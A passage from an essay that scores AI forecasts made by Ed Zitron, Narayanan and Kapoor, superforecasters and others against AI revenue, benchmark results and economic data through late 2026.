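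"Begins to collapse" is a looser phrase, and he can point to events in the fall of 2026 to support it. He had expected a cash shortage to hit OpenAI, data center developers and their lenders. One of his warning signs was that Blue Owl, which he considered the least demanding lender in the business, had pulled out of a $10 billion data center in Michigan. Tighter credit was one reason AI shares fell in November, and by December OpenAI was reportedly behind its revenue targets. If large AI companies fail in 2027, he could reasonably say that the collapse began in 2026.

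Zitron's timing within the year was poor. He published *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) on June 8, near the end of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%. Growth slowed to 47% in the next quarter.

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complained that people who call a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. He's right that the two aren't always the same. An engineer who says a bridge will fail because of a cracked beam deserves credit if the beam gives way two years later than expected. But Zitron's reasons in 2024, that businesses had little use for AI and that the models couldn't get much better, no longer hold. If the companies go bankrupt in 2027 because they ordered too many chips, he will have been right about the outcome, but not for the reasons he first gave.

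### What normal technology predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor keep an index of their most important essays, with a one-line claim under many of the titles. Several of these claims are predictions, though none has a deadline.

The oldest prediction, from June 2024, is "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Hardly anyone would deny this, since no company can increase its spending forever. Scaling could also run out in two ways, because more computing power might stop improving models, or it might keep improving them but cost too much. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's errors by 10%. Three such increases would cost about 1,000 times as much and cut errors by only 27% (1 − 0.9³), so a company might stop scaling even though it still improved models.

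Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. Models were still improving quickly, and Anthropic had promised hundreds of billions of dollars for future computing, which suggests it expected more computing to help. But much of the recent improvement came from new training methods and tools, and outsiders can't tell how much scaling contributed. To make their claim testable, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to name a year after which tenfold increases in computing would no longer bring similar gains. They would be wrong if those gains continued past that year.

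Their claim that AI's effects will take decades is more informative, because many people disagree with it. So far the evidence mostly supports it. Four years after ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI, yet revenue per worker was flat at most large American companies in figures Zitron quoted in October. Four years is too short to confirm the claim, though a radical change in the economy in that time would have refuted it.

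Annual growth of 15%, which MacAskill's side has bet on, would refute the slow-change theory. At that rate an economy doubles in five years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The theory's timescale of decades would also be wrong if most hospitals, law firms and schools had reorganized their work around AI by 2030. The theory could also turn out to have predicted too much change, if by 2050 AI had changed no more than the spreadsheet did.

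In May 2025 they wrote that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". This can be tested without agreeing on what AGI is, by looking for sudden impacts. If many industries that had been slow to use earlier models all changed at once within a year or two of some model's release, that would count against the claim. Nothing like that has happened across the economy.

Mathematics comes closest to being an exception, because AI improved so much at it between June and November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics has few of the obstacles they describe, since a proof needs no license, customer or clinical trial. That defense is reasonable, but it narrows their claim, because sudden effects are then possible wherever those obstacles are missing, including in some of the work inside AI companies.

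Their boldest forecast is the title of a June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". About 1.9 million Americans worked in software development and testing in 2024, according to The Argument. If that number fell by more than half while companies kept producing more software, the forecast would be wrong. The leading AI laboratories provide an early test because AI already writes most of their code. They still employ engineers, which is consistent with the forecast, but six months is little evidence for a forecast with no end date.

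They and the AI 2027 team both predicted that models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that has already largely happened.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had earlier corrected one of Marcus's lists of errors, scored 18 months of AI forecasts by many kinds of people. He concluded in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that the public and superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Only company leaders expected too much, by a small margin.

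Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be only 32% by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

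Forecasts for 2025 had been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with the results. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. The actual scores were 40.7% and 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. So Todd's prediction for FrontierMath was already out of date a year before its deadline, and the large surprise came in 2026.

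The superforecasters' trouble seems specific to AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 2022 tournament's 38 short-term questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Like most forecasters, Zitron underestimated AI progress, but his error was more extreme. The superforecasters expected progress but misjudged its speed, while he repeatedly denied that there was any significant progress. In *Reality Check*, he also ridiculed a report that OpenAI was forecasting more than $125 billion in revenue for 2029. That forecast may still prove wrong, but it no longer looks absurd, since OpenAI and one rival were already selling at a rate of $100 billion a year in mid-2026.

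Todd's results also weaken the case for the skeptics' general advice to distrust what AI executives say. The advice was sound for particular promises, such as Musk's that superhuman AI would arrive by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce. But on the forecasts Todd scored, someone who lowered the executives' figures a little would have done better than someone who ignored them.

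The evidence counts less against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they never said that models would improve slowly. The revenue figures suggest that customers are adopting AI faster than most people expected. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, which is consistent with their view that most of the economy has hardly begun to change.

Todd's comparison has limits. It is one writer's scoring, and it covers a period when AI progress sped up, which favors anyone who habitually expects rapid progress. The forecasts also tend to be right or wrong together, because a better model raises both test scores and revenue.
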